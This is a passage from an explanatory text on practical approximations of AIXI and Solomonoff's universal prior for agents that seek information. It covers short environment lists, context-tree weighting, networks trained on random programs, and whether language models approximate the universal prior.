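Choosing the action with the highest estimate adds another upward error. If ten actions all have a true gain of zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, the largest estimate is 0.077 bits on average. An agent that plans several steps ahead repeats this selection at every step where it has a choice. A simple precaution is to choose the plan with one set of simulations and estimate its gain with another.

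### Short lists of environments

The most direct substitute for the universal prior is a list of environments short enough to store. The agent can then calculate the weights, the forecasts and the one-step gain exactly, so it avoids the bare-predictor problem. AIXIjs, software Aslanides wrote for experiments with these agents, uses this approach in its mazes.

Even for a maze, the list must leave out most possible environments. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 6×6 grid with two types of tile has 2³⁶ possible layouts, or about 70 billion, which is too many to store. The simpler of the two models in the maze tests therefore leaves only the dispenser's location unknown, which gives 100 environments for a 10×10 grid. Because these differ only in that location, program length doesn't rank them usefully, and the standard experiments weight them equally.

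The other model covers many more mazes by treating each tile separately. Updating it is fast, but the agent can no longer list complete environments with their weights. The agent also can't learn connections between tiles, so finding a dispenser on one tile doesn't change its beliefs about any other. A universal prior would include short programs for mazes with repeated patterns, and an agent using it could learn such a pattern from a few tiles.

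Planning is approximate in both models. The software uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates random futures and gradually concentrates on the more promising ones. It chooses the next action to simulate by adding to each action's average score a bonus that shrinks the more often the search tries that action. With 100 environments, five actions, 600 simulations and a six-step horizon, a single decision requires up to about 1.8 million evaluations of environments. The search also wastes time on plans that return to the same place, because it does not use the structure of the maze.

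Aslanides reported that with very few simulations, even an agent that knew the true environment never found the dispenser. An agent therefore needs an adequate search as well as exact beliefs and forecasts. If its search misses the sequence LIFT, then LOOK, it will leave the cover on its sensor no matter how accurately it has calculated the gain of each single action.

Surprise-seeking agents pose another problem for the search, because the size of its bonus depends on the range of possible scores. With a list of 100 equally likely environments, the total reduction in entropy can't exceed 6.64 bits, but the Shannon agent's surprise has no upper limit. The programmer has to choose a limit arbitrarily, and the choice affects which plans the search explores.

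### Context trees

Context-tree weighting averages over a much larger family of environments without listing them. Each environment is a tree that uses the most recent symbols to select a probability for the next symbol. One tree might use only the last symbol, while another uses the last four if the last was a 1. Smaller trees receive more prior weight because they take fewer bits to describe.

The method can average over all 458,330 binary trees that use at most the last five symbols by updating only six nodes per symbol, because the trees share so many branches. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues combined this predictor with Monte Carlo tree search to make MC-AIXI-CTW, the best-known practical approximation of AIXI.

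The restriction to recent symbols excludes many simple programs. If an environment returns a 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, a short program can predict every percept, but no tree of limited depth can, because the gaps between the 1s eventually exceed its depth. An agent using context trees would then come to treat the 1s as rare random events. It would expect no information gain from studying the pattern, because it cannot represent it.

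Context trees have an advantage over neural networks for an agent that seeks information. The numbers stored at the nodes determine the posterior weights of the trees, so a designer can in principle separate uncertainty about the tree from noise. The standard forecast alone doesn't separate the two, and the designer must also decide whether learning the probabilities within a tree counts as information gain.

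### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network can learn to imitate Bayesian prediction without storing any hypotheses explicitly. The designer repeatedly draws an environment from a prior, generates a sequence from it, and trains the network to predict each symbol from those before it. The forecasts with the lowest average loss are those of the Bayesian mixture over the same prior. If the network is flexible enough and training succeeds completely, it will give the mixture's forecasts, even though its parameters stay fixed while it reads a new sequence.

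In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on samples from an approximation of Solomonoff's prior, M. The samples were the outputs of random programs in a small language with seven instructions. To keep the calculation finite, they stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols and gave it 200 memory cells. As limits on running time, program length and output length increase together, the distribution of outputs approaches M. With the limit fixed at 1,000 steps, however, a short program that needs 1,001 steps to print its first symbol contributes nothing.

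Each network trained on 64 million sequences. Larger networks generally predicted better, and all did better than a rough benchmark based on shortened versions of the programs that produced the data. Errors increased with program length, as expected from Solomonoff's bound. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, also improved slightly on separate tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

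For comparison, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained other networks on data from random context trees, for which context-tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian forecasts. The largest transformer matched these forecasts almost perfectly on sequences of 256 symbols, the training length. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, transformers failed, while LSTMs, another type of network, did much better. Planning adds to the history with each imagined step, so a long plan may take the predictor beyond the lengths at which it is reliable.

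Most random programs print nothing interesting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also considered drawing programs unevenly, which increased the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They prove that under mild conditions the result is still a universal prior, equivalent to choosing programs by ordinary coin flips on another universal machine. This is reassuring for long-run prediction but less so for choosing experiments, because changing the machine can substantially alter expected information gain.

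A trained network outputs only forecasts, so it has the full bare-predictor problem, but its internal states may contain more information than its forecasts. In 2020, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on coin-toss sequences and found that the networks' internal states corresponded to the counts of heads and tails that an exact Bayesian predictor would keep. One can use those counts to calculate the uncertainty about the coin's bias separately from the noise of the next toss. This would be much harder for a network trained on arbitrary programs, because nobody knows in advance which quantities it should track.

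Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks also predict passively. A version for agents would have to be trained on programs that take actions as inputs, and the training data would have to include enough different actions to make its forecasts reliable when the agent tries something new. Grau-Moya and colleagues caution that their results don't guarantee that the networks are universal predictors.

Later work has looked for more useful training data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) extends the approach to real-world data and finds that networks learn faster and generalise better if they are first trained on the results of random computations. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a generator that searches for training programs in a similar small language. Each program can read random input, so it can represent a noisy environment as well as a fixed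 sequence. These methods may well produce better predictors. But when a generator selects the programs, the selection helps determine the network's prior, which makes it harder to know what the resulting forecasts imply about an untested experiment.

### Whether language models approximate M

Some researchers see large language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction because they are trained to predict text, which comes partly from people describing, calculating and programming. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) constructs a set of programs from a model's training process and shows that the total weight they give any string is at most the weight the universal prior M gives it.

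This bound is weak evidence of a close approximation, because leaving out any of the programs in M also gives a lower total, and leaving out all of them gives zero. Troiani and Murfet's comparison of M with statistical models is stronger but also one-sided, since M may encode the data in far fewer bits than the model does. Neither result gives a way to calculate M or to bound the error in a particular forecast.

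*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good prediction and compression don't show that a network weights each program by 2 to the minus its length. A network can do both well by learning the statistical regularities of its data. This objection seems right, and it is especially relevant to information gain because two predictors can do equally well on ordinary text and still differ in which explanations they leave possible after an unusual experiment.

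An alternative is to train a system to represent its hypotheses explicitly. In 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would generate theories to explain its observations and answer questions by averaging over them, preferring theories with short descriptions. Because the theories are separate from the forecasts, such a system could compare each theory's predictions for an experiment and calculate the expected information gain directly. The approximation would then lie in which theories the system generates and how it weights them. If it never generates the true theory, it may calculate little or no expected gain from an experiment that would have revealed that theory.
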